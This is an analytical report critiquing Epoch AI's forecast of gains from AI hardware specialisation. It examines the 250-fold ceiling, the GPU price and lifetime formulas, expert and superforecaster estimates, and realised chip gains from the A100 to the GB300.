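The 90th percentile of h is only six times the 10th, but eight years of compounding make the corresponding gains differ by a factor of about 50 by 2030. In 1% of runs, h is above 0.53, which means that specialisation alone more than triples chip speed every year.

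By 2030 the average gain is about 33, more than five times the median, and nearly half of that average comes from the 6% of runs that have reached the ceiling. Without a ceiling the average would be infinite, because as h increases, the gain grows faster than the probability falls. The expected gain from specialisation therefore depends heavily on the choice of ceiling, while the median for 2030 doesn't depend on it.

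The same curve gives the share of runs that reach the ceiling of 250, or 2.40 OOM. To reach it in the eight years to 2030, a run needs an h of at least 2.40 ÷ 8 = 0.30. The natural logarithm of 0.30 is −1.20, which is (−1.20 + 2.30) ÷ 0.715 = 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. About 6% of a bell curve lies above that point, so that share of runs reaches the ceiling by 2030. To reach it by 2050, a run needs an h of at least 0.086.

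| Year | Smallest h that reaches 250 | Share of runs at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.30 | 6% |
| 2040 | 0.13 | 35% |
| 2050 | 0.086 | 59% |
| 2100 | 0.031 | 95% |

The range of possible gains thus widens for some years and then narrows again, until almost every run has a gain of 250. No run exceeds 250 or settles at 10 or 50. The distribution represents uncertainty about when the gains will arrive, but not about their final size.

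Epoch AI models gains from better algorithms differently from gains from specialisation. For algorithms, it draws a new limit in each run, and progress slows gradually as it nears that limit. Specialisation gains continue at full speed until they reach their ceiling, then stop.

This makes some reasonable views hard to express. Suppose someone expects a new type of chip to bring a quick tenfold gain and then almost nothing, roughly as happened with Bitcoin mining. In the model, a high h gives the early jump but then keeps rising to 250, and a low h limits the gain for a few decades but removes the jump. The user can't fix this by choosing different percentiles, because the problem is the shape of the path.

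### Where does the ceiling of 250 come from?

Epoch AI caps the remaining gains at a factor of 250 and explains why in a footnote. It describes the first TPU as 15 to 30 times as fast as a GPU of its time that wasn't designed for AI. Later TPUs, such as the third, added another order of magnitude per chip in similar floating-point formats. More Tensor Cores and shorter number formats could together add a further one or two orders of magnitude, but such improvements will probably run out in the short to medium term.

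The footnote doesn't show how these figures lead to 250. Multiplying the first TPU's gain by the later one gives 150 to 300, which includes 250. The estimate of what Tensor Cores and shorter numbers could still add is only 10 to 100, which by itself would imply a ceiling of 100 or less.

The TPU figures are also too high for this purpose. The range of 15 to 30 comes from a sentence in which Jouppi and colleagues compare the TPU with both a GPU and a CPU. The TPU was 13.2 times as fast as the GPU on an unweighted average of Google's six applications, and 15.3 times as fast on an average weighted by use. In performance per watt, which Google used as a stand-in for performance per dollar, a TPU server was 14 to 16 times as good as a GPU server. Google's original goal was a tenfold improvement in cost-performance over GPUs, so the chip probably met it, but by a much smaller margin than a factor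 of 30 would suggest.

Much of this advantage came from using 8-bit numbers, but Epoch AI describes the possible gain as equivalent to more FLOP/s at a given floating-point precision. With 16-bit numbers, the TPU would run at a quarter of its speed on work limited by arithmetic and about half its speed on work limited mostly by loading weights, so its advantage over the GPU would be between 3 and 8 times. Part of the remaining advantage came from Google's response deadlines, which don't matter for training, the only work covered by the Direct Approach forecast.

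It is hard to know what the additional order of magnitude refers to. Jouppi and colleagues list no floating-point speed for the first TPU, so the two chips can't be compared in similar floating-point formats, and the footnote doesn't name another chip. Later TPUs also benefited from newer transistors. Epoch AI acknowledges that transistors often explain a large part of the progress in accelerators, but its baseline already includes those gains, so counting them again would make the ceiling too high.

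A larger difficulty is that all these gains had already happened by 2022, and the ceiling applies only to gains after that. Nvidia had by then been selling GPUs with Tensor Cores for five years. If the simulation started from a chip without them, the ceiling would be easier to reach, because roughly the first 15-fold would consist of gains that buyers already had.

The 250-fold gain seems to come on top of Tensor Cores, because the starting level appears to include them already. Epoch AI chose its assumptions to give 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar in 2023, in line with what GPUs were delivering in large training runs. An H100 that costs $30,000, runs at 40% of its 16-bit peak and lasts 1.6 years (the lifetime the model implies at the median h) would do about 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar. On its 32-bit cores alone, it would do about a fifteenth as many, well below the starting level.

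Past TPU gains are weak evidence for a future gain of 250 times. The first TPU was compared with an Nvidia GPU that wasn't designed for neural networks, whereas today's chips are. For training, the clearest remaining gains are a factor of 3.4 to 6 from replacing 16-bit arithmetic with 4-bit on a GB300, and at most 2.5 from better utilisation. Multiplied together, these give 8.5 to 15. Reaching 250 would take another factor of 17 to 29 from chips that work in some new way, which is possible, but the footnote gives no reason to expect it. The very large gains that companies claim for more specialised chips are mostly in generating text, so they wouldn't make training much cheaper.

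The figure of 250 is a ceiling rather than a prediction, so setting it too high has little effect while most runs are far below it. It matters more in later decades. The reason for having a ceiling is that gains from specialisation will run out in the short to medium term, but in the model they continue until 2046 on the median path and until 2082 on the 10th-percentile path. If they end sooner, the total gain at the median h would be well below 250. It would be about 20, for example, if they ended in 2035.

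### From speed to operations per dollar

Faster chips make training cheaper only if a dollar buys more operations. Epoch AI calculates this as

operations per dollar = speed × lifetime in seconds ÷ $5,000

lifetime in years = 1.2 ÷ (r + 0.1)

where r is that year's growth in speed, so 30% growth means an r of 0.3.

The $5,000 figure, a sixth of what an H100 cost in early 2023, is better understood as a conversion factor than as a price. Epoch AI chose it to make the formula give the right number of operations per dollar in 2023, so it corrects for everything else the formula gets wrong, including a speed based on 32-bit numbers.

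Keeping the price fixed is a stronger assumption, because it means that a GPU twice as fast always costs the same. In the forum discussion of *Predicting GPU performance*, which provides the baseline, one of the researchers told a reader that they had originally wanted to project speed per dollar but found it hard to estimate how prices would develop.

Epoch AI found that prices rose 5.5-fold between Nvidia's P100 and GB300, or 0.08 OOM a year. If that rate continued, it would cancel about four-fifths of the median gain from specialisation. This comparison slightly overstates the effect, since part of the higher price pays for the GB300's second die. But a forecast that counts the extra speed should also count what buyers pay for it.

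The lifetime formula is meant to account for obsolescence. At 30% growth a year, a GPU lasts 3 years, and if progress stops, it lasts 12. For growth rates between about 20% and 130% a year, the formula is equivalent to replacing a GPU once new ones are roughly twice as fast. Specialisation therefore makes each new GPU faster but also shortens the time its owner uses it.

The next table shows both effects, assuming the baseline grows by 29% a year until 2030. The last three columns compare operations per dollar with what they would be without further specialisation.

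| Percentile of h | Total growth in speed a year | GPU lifetime (years) | Operations per dollar, 2023 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No specialisation | 29% | 3.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10th | 42% | 2.3 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 50th | 63% | 1.6 | 0.68 | 1.1 | 3.4 |
| 90th | 130% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.6 | 28 |

In 2023, faster specialisation makes computation more expensive. On the 90th-percentile path, chips are 1.78 times as fast as they would have been without specialisation, but owners replace them after 10 months instead of 3 years, so a dollar buys half as many operations. The gain in speed takes two to three years to make up for the shorter lifetime. By 2030, the median path has a 6.3-fold gain in speed, but a dollar buys only 3.4 times as many operations.

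This loss lasts only until a path reaches the ceiling, when its growth falls back to the baseline rate and the lifetime returns to 3 years. On the 90th-percentile path this happens around 2032, and operations per dollar jump by a factor of 3.6 even though chips have just stopped becoming more specialised. Once the baseline levels off too, the lifetime rises to 12 years, and operations per dollar increase by another factor of about four.

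This is partly reasonable, because owners would keep a GPU longer and spread its price over more years if progress slowed. But a sudden jump in its lifetime is unrealistic, since buyers would see the slowdown coming and plan for longer use. The short lifetimes are also doubtful. On the median path, a GPU bought in early 2023 would reach the end of its useful life by late 2024, but companies still paid about $26,000 for new H100s in 2025, which they wouldn't do if they considered the chip obsolete.

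### Two inconsistencies in the printed formulas

In its appendix, Epoch AI prints the specialisation gain as

10^max((t − 2022) × h, log₁₀ 250)

The formula should use "min" instead of "max", because a ceiling requires the smaller of the two numbers. With "max", the gain would be 250 from the first year and would start growing when it should have stopped.

| Gain at the median h | 2022 | 2030 | 2060 |
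|---|---|---|---|
| With "min" | 1 | 6 | 250 |
| With "max", as printed | 250 | 250 | about 6,500 |

This looks like a notation error. In the main text, Epoch AI describes gains that accumulate up to a limit, and the starting level of 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar also fits only "min". If the gain were already 250 in 2023, that starting level would imply a baseline GPU running at just 83 billion FLOP/s, about 1/800 of an H100's speed on 32-bit numbers.

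In the study behind the baseline, published by Epoch AI, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu had similarly used "max" in one formula for the limits on both transistor size and the number of cores. The printed formula is correct for transistor size, which falls towards a minimum, but wrong for the number of cores, which rises towards a maximum.

The second inconsistency is harder to resolve. In the footnote on lifetimes, Epoch AI divides 1.2 by the growth rate plus 0.1, but in the appendix it replaces the growth rate with the growth ratio, which is this year's speed divided by last year's. With 30% growth, the rate is 0.3 and the ratio is 1.3.

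| Yearly growth in speed | Lifetime by the footnote (years) | Lifetime by the appendix (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 1.1 |
| 30% | 3 | 0.86 |
| 63% (median h) | 1.6 | 0.69 |
| 130% (90th percentile) | 0.85 | 0.50 |

Epoch AI must have meant what the footnote says, since the footnote gives 3 years and 12 years as worked examples and the appendix formula produces neither. It also makes no sense for a GPU to become obsolete after 13 months in a world without progress.

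We can't tell from the starting level which formula the simulation used, because both imply a plausible speed for a top GPU of that time. To reach 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar at the median h, the GPU would need to run at about 39 trillion FLOP/s with the footnote's lifetime, or about 91 trillion with the appendix's.

With the appendix formula, specialisation shortens lifetimes much less than with the footnote's formula, so the median path's gain in operations per dollar by 2030 would be 5.1 instead of 3.4. But lifetimes would also stay close to a year after progress stops, and each dollar would then buy one-eleventh as many operations as with the footnote's formula. That difference is as large as the gain from ten years of specialisation at the median rate.

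## What do experts say about future gains, and how were they asked?

Experts' published figures for future gains in AI hardware range from about 0.07 to 0.34 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or 18% to more than 100%. Much of this spread arises because the highest figures include software or even new AI models. Only two figures cover specialisation alone. One comes from a poll inside Epoch AI, and the other from a forecaster who said she hadn't interviewed any hardware experts.

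### Epoch AI's internal poll

Epoch AI based its range for the yearly gain from specialisation on "an internal poll". The range works out at 0.04 to 0.25 orders of magnitude a year. Epoch AI didn't publish the question, the number of respondents, their answers or how it combined them. Its researchers answered a similar poll about progress in algorithms, so they probably answered this one too. They know the data on AI progress well but may not know what a chip designer could still improve.

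How a pollster combines answers can greatly change the width of the resulting range. Suppose one respondent gives an 80% interval of 0.02 to 0.10 and another gives 0.10 to 0.50. Taking the geometric means of their lower and upper ends gives a range of 0.045 to 0.22. Its upper end is about five times its lower end, the same ratio as in each respondent's own interval, even though the two intervals meet only at 0.10. If the pollster instead treats each respondent as equally likely to be right and mixes their two lognormal curves, the 80% interval is about 0.026 to 0.38. Epoch AI's range could therefore come from people who broadly agreed or strongly disagreed.

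The wording could also have affected the answers. Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar reproduce the interactive tool's label, "Growth in FLOP/s/$ from hardware specialization", but the description under it is about hardware performance and doesn't mention dollars. Someone who expects specialisation to make chips faster by 0.18 OOM a year and more expensive by 0.08 would answer 0.10 if they followed the label and 0.18 if they followed the description. If the poll used the label and respondents took it literally, they had already subtracted the price rises, and the model's fixed GPU price is less of a problem than it seems.

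Epoch AI later replaced its poll on algorithms with a measurement. The polled interval was 0.35 to 0.75 orders of magnitude a year, with a midpoint of 0.55. The measured rate for computer vision was 0.4, which is below the midpoint, but one comparison can't show that Epoch AI's researchers tend to guess too high. The update log records no such replacement for the specialisation rate, which is harder to measure because gains from architecture have to be separated from gains from transistors.

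### Ajeya Cotra's factor of six

In 2020, Cotra expected specialisation to bring a one-time gain of about 6 times within 5 to 10 years, or 0.08 to 0.16 orders of magnitude a year over that period. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* quotes the reasoning behind this estimate, which multiplies a factor of 3 from more efficient communication within the chip by a factor of 2 from using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones.

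The factor of 3 looks too high. Cotra assumed that communication made up 70–80% of a GPU's cost and that designers could bring this closer to the cost of arithmetic. If the two became equal, the GPU would cost 40–60% as much as before, a gain of only 1.7 to 2.5 times. Combined with the factor of 2 from shorter numbers, that gives 3.3 to 5 instead of 6. Developers have since started training with 8-bit numbers, so the factor of 2 no longer counts as a future gain.

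Cotra called her hardware estimates "unusually unstable" and expected that a conversation with an expert could easily change her mind. But readers can find and correct weak steps in her published reasoning, which they can't do with Epoch AI's poll.

### The tournament's price forecasts

For the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 89 experts on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and related subjects. In one question, participants forecast the lowest price of 1 GFLOPS (a billion floating-point operations per second) on a widely used processor by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. They gave their 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles in 2021 dollars.

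Hadshar converted the superforecasters' prices for 2024 into operations per dollar, and calculated the halving times of their forecast prices between 2024 and 2050. The last two rows follow from those halving times.

| Superforecasters' group forecast | Median | Lowest prices (5th percentile) | Highest prices (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per dollar, 2024 | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
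| Years for the price to halve, 2024–2050 | 4.1 | 2.6 | 7.5 |
| Total fall in price by 2050 | 81-fold | 1,000-fold | 11-fold |
| OOM a year | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

At a steady rate, the median price would fall 2.8-fold between 2024 and 2030. About 31 superforecasters answered the question. Fewer experts did. Between 14 and 21 answered each of the tournament's questions on computing and algorithms, and only 5 or 6 of them specialized in AI.

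The median forecast is well below the historical trend. Epoch AI found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.95 years for the best GPUs and every 2.07 years for the GPUs that researchers typically used for machine learning. Even the superforecasters' fastest path is slower than the 2.07-year trend. Slower progress is a reasonable forecast for 2050, since transistors may stop shrinking long before then. Some forecasters gave reasons to expect a slowdown, including physical limits and the risk of a war over Taiwan, while others thought optical computing or another new technology could make prices fall faster.

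Bad data probably also had a large effect. The question's description referred to a Wikipedia article with outdated prices, and many forecasters used it as their starting point. One team reported that five of its eight members had used faulty data and that this made its forecast faulty for every date. Some participants predicted future prices higher than those buyers could already get.

Hadshar concluded in 2023 that the superforecasters' 2024 forecast was already wrong, because Epoch AI's latest estimate of operations per dollar was outside their 90% interval. Cotra's revised forecast for 2025, 3.8 × 10¹⁸, was closer. But this conclusion depends on how one counts operations per dollar. The starting level in Epoch AI's forecast, 4 × 10¹⁷ for 2023, is inside the interval. The earlier estimate for an H100, 7 × 10¹⁷, equals the superforecasters' median, but it would be 4 × 10¹⁸ if the chip ran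 at peak performance for four years.

Scoring the original question in dollars per GFLOPS doesn't require the assumptions about lifetime and utilisation, but it still requires one about precision, because the question, as Hadshar quotes it, doesn't specify a number format. At $26,000, an H100 costs 2.6 cents per GFLOPS on 16-bit numbers and 39 cents on 32-bit numbers.

Even a clear version of this question wouldn't isolate specialisation. Better transistors and lower profit margins also reduce the price of a GFLOPS, while faster memory doesn't. One tournament team suggested that FLOP rates might stop rising while designers improved memory instead. The Forecasting Research Institute and Hadshar thought the question differed too much from Epoch AI's specialisation input to compare the two directly, and left it out when they put other tournament forecasts into Epoch AI's model.

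### Later questions about chips

Later forecasting questions don't address gains from architecture and scale any more directly. In *What will be the relative performance of a $400 GPU* (2024), users of the forecasting site Metaculus predicted how a $400 Nvidia card in December 2030 would compare with the RTX 4060, an existing gaming card. Their median was 236, and the middle half of the forecast ran from 177 to 326. If the RTX 4060 counts as 100, the median implies growth of about 0.06 orders of magnitude a year from when the question opened. Only six people had answered, and a cheap gaming card has little of the hardware that makes AI accelerators fast.

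The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, that would suit a question on specialisation well. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes the fourth round, the closest so far to that subject. It mainly covered AI research and development, technology companies' valuations and hiring, and the building of very large datacentres, rather than how much computation a chip provides per dollar.

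### Goals and conjectures from chip specialists

People who design AI hardware have published much larger numbers, but not in response to a survey. *AI+HW 2035*, the research roadmap mentioned earlier, has 30 authors, including some at Nvidia, Google, AMD, IBM and OpenAI. Chen and colleagues define success as making AI training and inference 1,000 times as efficient in ten years, or 0.30 OOM a year. They want to measure "intelligence per joule", or useful results per unit of energy. The improvement would have to come from new devices, stacked memory, architectures, compilers and AI models together.

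This is a goal, so it needs to be ambitious more than likely, and Chen and colleagues give no probability of reaching it. They also call for national initiatives and shared infrastructure, and a thousandfold target helps to make that case. Nvidia claimed a gain of the same size in the decade to 2023, but that was in peak speed, which is much easier to raise than useful results per joule.

The other large number comes from a dinner. SIGARCH (2026) published an account of an evening in San Francisco in April 2026, where 20 invited guests discussed what computers would look like in 2035. David Patterson and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, were co-hosts. The guests conjectured that the world would do 10,000 times as much AI inference in five years:

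50 (better algorithms) × 50 (better systems and hardware) × 4 (more datacentres) = 10,000

A 50-fold gain in five years is 0.34 OOM a year. The account gives two reasons to expect it from systems and hardware: specialisation will make chips much more efficient, and AI will make specialised chips faster and cheaper to design. Both are plausible, but neither explains why the gain would be 50-fold rather than 10-fold or 100-fold. The unit is also unclear. Since the formula multiplies the hardware gain by growth in datacentres, the gain is presumably in inference per unit of datacentre capacity, which could be a megawatt or a dollar's worth of equipment.

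The evening took place under the Chatham House Rule, so nobody may reveal who said what, and a reader can't tell whether 50 was the view of most guests or one guest's suggestion that the others didn't dispute. Three months earlier, Patterson's long-time co-author John Hennessy had said that designers had largely used up the easy gains from specialised chips.

The dinner guests' figures also differ from the roadmap's. Together, the guests' gains from algorithms and hardware would make inference 2,500 times as efficient in five years, far more than Chen and colleagues hope to achieve in ten. This is odd because Jason Cong, Azalia Mirhoseini and Sophia Shao took part in both projects. It's probably best to read both numbers as meaning "a great deal". The overlap in participants is also a reason not to count them as independent opinions.

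### What each figure includes

The table puts the five figures in the same unit, but that doesn't make them comparable.

| Source | OOM a year | Gain per | Process | Architecture | Software | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's poll | 0.10 (0.04–0.25) | Chip or dollar | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Cotra | 0.08–0.16, for 5–10 years | Dollar | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tournament superforecasters | 0.07 (0.04–0.12) | Dollar | Yes | Peak speed only | No | No |
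| Chen and colleagues (goal) | 0.30 | Joule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SIGARCH (conjecture) | 0.34 | Not stated | Not stated | Yes | Probably | No |

All of these figures except the last could be roughly right about the same future. If, over ten years, better transistors made AI hardware 4 times as good, and architecture added a factor of 8, software a factor of 2 and new AI models a factor of 16, Chen and colleagues would see a gain of 1,024 times, or 0.30 OOM a year, and consider their goal met. Someone measuring only architecture, as Epoch AI's poll was meant to, would find 0.09 OOM a year. For simplicity, this example assumes that each factor applies equally per joule and per dollar before prices change.

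The tournament's measure, the price of a GFLOPS, would improve even less. If only a factor of 2 from architecture raised peak speed, and chip prices per unit of hardware doubled, that price would fall by a factor of 4 × 2 ÷ 2 = 4, or 0.06 OOM a year. Even if the dinner guests' measure included better transistors, it would rise in this example by a factor of 4 × 8 × 2 = 64, or 0.18 OOM a year, about half of what they conjectured.

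A forecaster who wants a value for specialisation therefore can't average the five rows. It would be better to subtract the gains that come from other sources, but Chen and colleagues don't divide their thousandfold goal into parts. If new models supplied a factor of 50, which the dinner guests expect in five years, everything else would have to supply the remaining factor of 20 over the decade. That is 0.13 OOM a year, including the gains from better transistors.

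### Who answers, and how sure they are

Specialists know most about which designs could work, but they also have reasons to be optimistic. Several of the dinner guests work for companies that sell or design AI chips, and the sponsor, the Laude Institute, had just announced awards for ambitious AI research. People who think the field is nearly exhausted are less likely to work in it or to attend a dinner like this. The guests may have been sincere, but a different guest list could easily have produced a different number.

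The tournament's results suggest that experts' optimism about their own field can make their forecasts more or less accurate. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known answers but doesn't report a result for the GFLOPS question. On four AI benchmarks, the experts gave an average probability of 25% to the progress that occurred and the superforecasters gave 10%, so the more optimistic experts were more accurate. For green hydrogen, the experts expected a 2024 price of $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual price was $7.50, so the experts were further off. AI hardware could turn out like either case. It has improved quickly in the past, as AI benchmark results have, but cheaper chips also require factories and materials, as cheaper hydrogen does.

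Forecasters have been too confident in both directions. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time it did. Metaculus' *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)*, which asked how much graphics benchmark performance a dollar would buy, missed in the opposite direction. For one date, the median forecast was 68, with only a 2% chance of a result below 40, and the result was below 40. Events with a 2% probability do happen, so two examples can't establish how often forecasters' intervals fail, but they are a reason to widen an interval based on a few people's intuition.

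In the tournament, the median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. Yet even the medians didn't beat a simple rule that extended past trends, partly because many questions were about things that change slowly. A poll of experts about chips should therefore show them the trend first, then ask what will make growth differ from it.

### Averaging rates and averaging multiples

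A group's average forecast depends on whether the pollster averages yearly rates or total gains. Suppose three experts expect specialisation to add 0.04, 0.10 and 0.25 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Over ten years, those rates compound to total gains of 2.5, 10 and 316 times.

| Way of combining the three forecasts | Gain after ten years |
|---|---|
| Take the median | 10 times |
| Average the rates (0.13 OOM a year) | 20 times |
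| Average the total gains | 110 times |

If each expert is equally likely to be right, the expected gain is about 110 times, the average of 2.5, 10 and 316. A pollster who averages the rates instead would report an expected gain of 20 times, which is too low by a factor of more than five. The error grows with time and is still small after two years, when averaging the rates gives 1.8 times and averaging the total gains gives 2.0 times.

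Averaging the gains makes the result depend almost entirely on the most optimistic expert, who supplies 96% of the total. The median avoids this and gives the same forecast whether one starts from rates or from gains, but it ignores how high the most optimistic forecast is. For a question such as when training will become cheap enough, it's better to run the calculation separately with each expert's distribution and then combine the resulting probabilities than to reduce the experts' answers to one number first.

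### What a better question would ask

A good question would keep the job the same while the hardware changes, so training and running a model need separate questions. For running a model, the question could be how many tokens per dollar the best system on sale at the end of 2031 will generate with a particular open model, compared with a GB300 today. The cost should include purchase, power and networking. The question would also have to fix the GB300's price and software, the length of the conversations, the speed each user gets, and the quality of the answers. With quality fixed, shorter number formats would count only if the model still worked well.

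Respondents would then estimate how much of that improvement the old design would have achieved with the new transistors. Nobody can look up the answer, so the organisers would need to agree in advance on how to determine it, for example by having a panel of chip engineers estimate the old design's speed on the new process. Forecasts of the total gain could still be scored exactly, and those scores would show which respondents to trust most on the split between transistors and design.

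Respondents should give percentiles for the total gain by several dates, rather than a single yearly rate, and separate percentiles for the largest gain they think specialisation will ever bring. They should all receive the same current data on prices and performance, not another outdated Wikipedia table, and answer privately before any discussion. Publishing each answer with the respondent's field and employer would let readers check whether chip designers and outsiders disagree.

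The organisers also have to decide who will judge the result and which data they will use. In Metaculus' *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop* (2018), 47 people forecast the price of a trillion operations per second, and their median forecast was $26.50. Metaculus resolved the question as "Ambiguous", so nobody found out whether the forecasts were right.

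## How well do the forecast's assumptions hold up, and which ones matter most?

From 2022 to 2026, specialisation probably made AI chips 1.6 to 2.9 times as good for training, on top of ordinary GPU progress. The median path in Epoch AI's forecast implies 2.5 times, so its yearly rate looks reasonable so far. The assumptions that the price of a GPU never changes and that gains continue at full speed until they reach a ceiling look worse. Neither has much effect on the forecast's nearest dates, because spending and algorithms contribute far more growth than specialisation.

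### What the baseline already contains

If an improvement is in both the baseline and the specialisation gain, the forecast counts it twice. To build the baseline, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu started with 21 features of GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, such as memory size and clock speed, and dropped those that didn't track a GPU's speed, didn't change steadily over time or had no plausible causal link to speed. Six were left, of which they used two: the number of cores and the process size, the nominal length that names a process node. Their fitted formula is

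log₁₀(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log₁₀(cores) − 0.40 × log₁₀(process size in nm)

Doubling the cores raises speed 1.9-fold, and halving the process size raises it 1.3-fold. The number of cores grew by 0.111 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year while process size fell by 0.063, which gives

0.92 × 0.111 + 0.40 × 0.063 = 0.127 OOM a year

That is a doubling every 2.4 years for a typical GPU. The fastest GPUs, which the forecast uses, doubled every 2.69 years.

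Four-fifths of the 0.127 OOM a year comes from adding cores, which mostly took more transistors. Transistor counts doubled every 2.68 years and core counts every 2.70, so the number of transistors per core barely changed. Smaller transistors account for about 0.093 OOM a year of the growth and larger dies for about 0.019, which leaves only about 0.016, or 4% a year, for higher clock speeds and better design together. Architecture therefore contributed little to the past trend, at least if designers get no credit for keeping so many cores busy.

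This makes "over and above" fairly easy to interpret. Matrix units, shorter number formats, faster memory and higher utilisation all count as specialisation, because the baseline measures only the peak speed of ordinary cores on 32-bit numbers. Parallelism is harder to classify, because Epoch AI lists it among the gains from specialisation, but the baseline already includes every added core.

The overlap between the baseline and gains from specialisation grows in the baseline's last years. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran 1,000 simulations with different physical limits. In the median simulation, transistors stop shrinking around 2030, but the number of cores keeps growing until about 2033 because each core uses fewer transistors. This gain is purely architectural, and three years of it at the old rate would double a GPU's speed. A forecaster who also counts simpler cores as specialisation counts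 this doubling twice. Adding ordinary 32-bit cores also leaves less room for matrix units, since the same transistor can't be part of both.

In a forum discussion of Epoch AI's projection, a reader objected that process size is a made-up number and that transistor density would be a better predictor. Process names do overstate the gain in density. Going by the names, 16 times as many circuits should fit in the same area at 3 nm as at 12 nm, but the scaling table in *Defying Moore* gives 6.7 times. The error matters less than it seems because process size directly contributes only a fifth of the projected growth, but it could still make the projection wrong about when transistors will stop shrinking.

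The final speed the study forecasts is also very uncertain. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu expect GPUs to level off between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 32-bit numbers. The H100 reached about two-thirds of the lower figure in 2022, so the baseline could allow a further gain of 1.5-fold to 15-fold over that chip.

They also convert this limit into 10²² to 10²³ operations per dollar, which appears to be a mistake. A GPU running at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for three years does about 10²² operations. At $5,000 per GPU, the correct range would be about 2 × 10¹⁸ to 2 × 10¹⁹ operations per dollar. Epoch AI's later forecast uses a separate conversion without this error.

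### How much did specialisation add from 2022 to 2026?

At the median rate of 0.10 OOM a year, specialisation should have contributed a factor of 2.5 by 2026, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10. The estimate of the actual gain below is an original calculation, not a published result. It divides the improvement in real chips by the improvement that a baseline predicts:

realised gain = improvement in chips ÷ improvement in the baseline

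This compares Nvidia's A100, the standard chip for large training runs in 2022, with the GB300, which accounted for more than half of AI chip spending at the end of 2025. On 16-bit numbers, the A100 does 312 trillion operations per second and the GB300's Blackwell GPU does about 2,500 trillion, or 8 times as many. The Blackwell GPU has two large dies and the A100 has one, so each die is 4 times as fast. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's trend for the fastest GPUs gives a 2.8-fold speedup over four years, so the speedup per die was 1.4 times the trend's.

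The other baseline is Epoch AI's older trend, in which performance per dollar grew by 0.122 orders of magnitude a year, or 3.1-fold in four years. In Epoch AI's recent data, the GB300 offers 3.7 times as many bit-operations per dollar as the A100. The GB300's score seems to use its 4-bit speed, which, measured in bit-operations, is 1.5 times its speed at 8 or 16 bits. Dividing by 1.5 gives a 2.5-fold improvement at a fixed precision, less than the baseline's 3.1-fold.

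Using fewer bits per number counts as specialisation, so the table also shows the result if developers trained at 16 bits in 2022 and at fewer bits in 2026. The last row is based on the earlier estimate that 4-bit training is 3.4 times as fast as 16-bit training when 15% of the arithmetic stays at 16 bits.

| Training format in 2026 | Realised gain, speed per die | Realised gain, performance per dollar |
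|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 8-bit | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| Mostly 4-bit | 4.9 | 2.7 |

The 8-bit row is probably the fairest. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank analysis of export policy, found that leading AI companies used 8-bit numbers more often than 4-bit ones, even on Blackwell chips. It found no evidence that they trained large models at 4 bits in a way that used Blackwell's extra speed. Four-bit training has probably spread since then, which would move the answer towards the last row.

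The estimate per die depends heavily on the starting chip. The H100 was already shipping by October 2022. If the comparison starts with the H100 and covers three years, the 8-bit gain per die falls from 2.9 to about 1.2, which is below the forecast's 80% interval for three years (1.3 to 5.6). The estimate per dollar hardly changes, at 1.7, because the H100 cost much more than the A100.

The choice of price trend matters less. Epoch AI's faster trend for machine-learning GPUs lowers the four-year gain from 1.6 to 1.3, and its slower trend for the best GPUs raises it to 1.9. Epoch AI suspects the machine-learning trend is too fast, because laboratories also moved to better GPUs as their budgets grew.

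These gains are close to what one of the baseline's researchers suggested in the discussion of Epoch AI's projection. He thought a 2.5-year doubling time for price-performance was too optimistic in the long run, but that specialisation or other breakthroughs could bring it to 2 years or less. Shortening the doubling time from 2.5 to 2 years adds 0.03 OOM a year, or a factor of 1.3 over four years. He also said he could imagine either very high or very low gains from specialised hardware.

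All these figures are for peak arithmetic, which suits a forecast about training. The gain for running models is harder to estimate. IFP found that the older H200 offers about as much memory bandwidth per dollar as the B300, so the two are nearly equally cost-effective for many uses, though the B300 is up to five times as cost-effective on the work that suits it best. Li estimates that a GB300 can serve eight times as many AI agents as a Hopper chip. It costs about 1.7 times as much, so it serves just under five times as many agents per dollar, which is consistent with IFP's finding. Nvidia advertised a 30-fold advantage for Blackwell by comparing speed per GPU, using different number formats and choosing a task that favoured large networks of chips.

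### What buyers paid

The forecast assumes a fixed GPU price of $5,000, which can be checked against Epoch AI's later estimates of what buyers paid. Those estimates draw on company revenues, analysts' reports and news articles.

| GPU | Estimated price |
|---|---|
| A100, 2022–2023 | $10,000–15,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2023 | $27,000–35,000 |
| H100 and H200, 2025 | $22,000–30,000 |
| GB200 | $33,000–42,000 |
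| GB300 | $38,000–49,000 |

Even without a profit margin, $5,000 would be too low, since Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to manufacture. But the $5,000 serves as a conversion factor, so the problem is that it doesn't reflect the rise in chip prices after 2023. A GB300 costs about 1.4 times as much as an H100 did in 2023 and 3.5 times as much as an A100 did. In the model's units, the price should have risen from $5,000 to between $7,000 and $18,000. A 1.4-fold rise reduces the median specialisation gain from 2.5 to 1.8, and a 3.5-fold rise more than cancels the gain.

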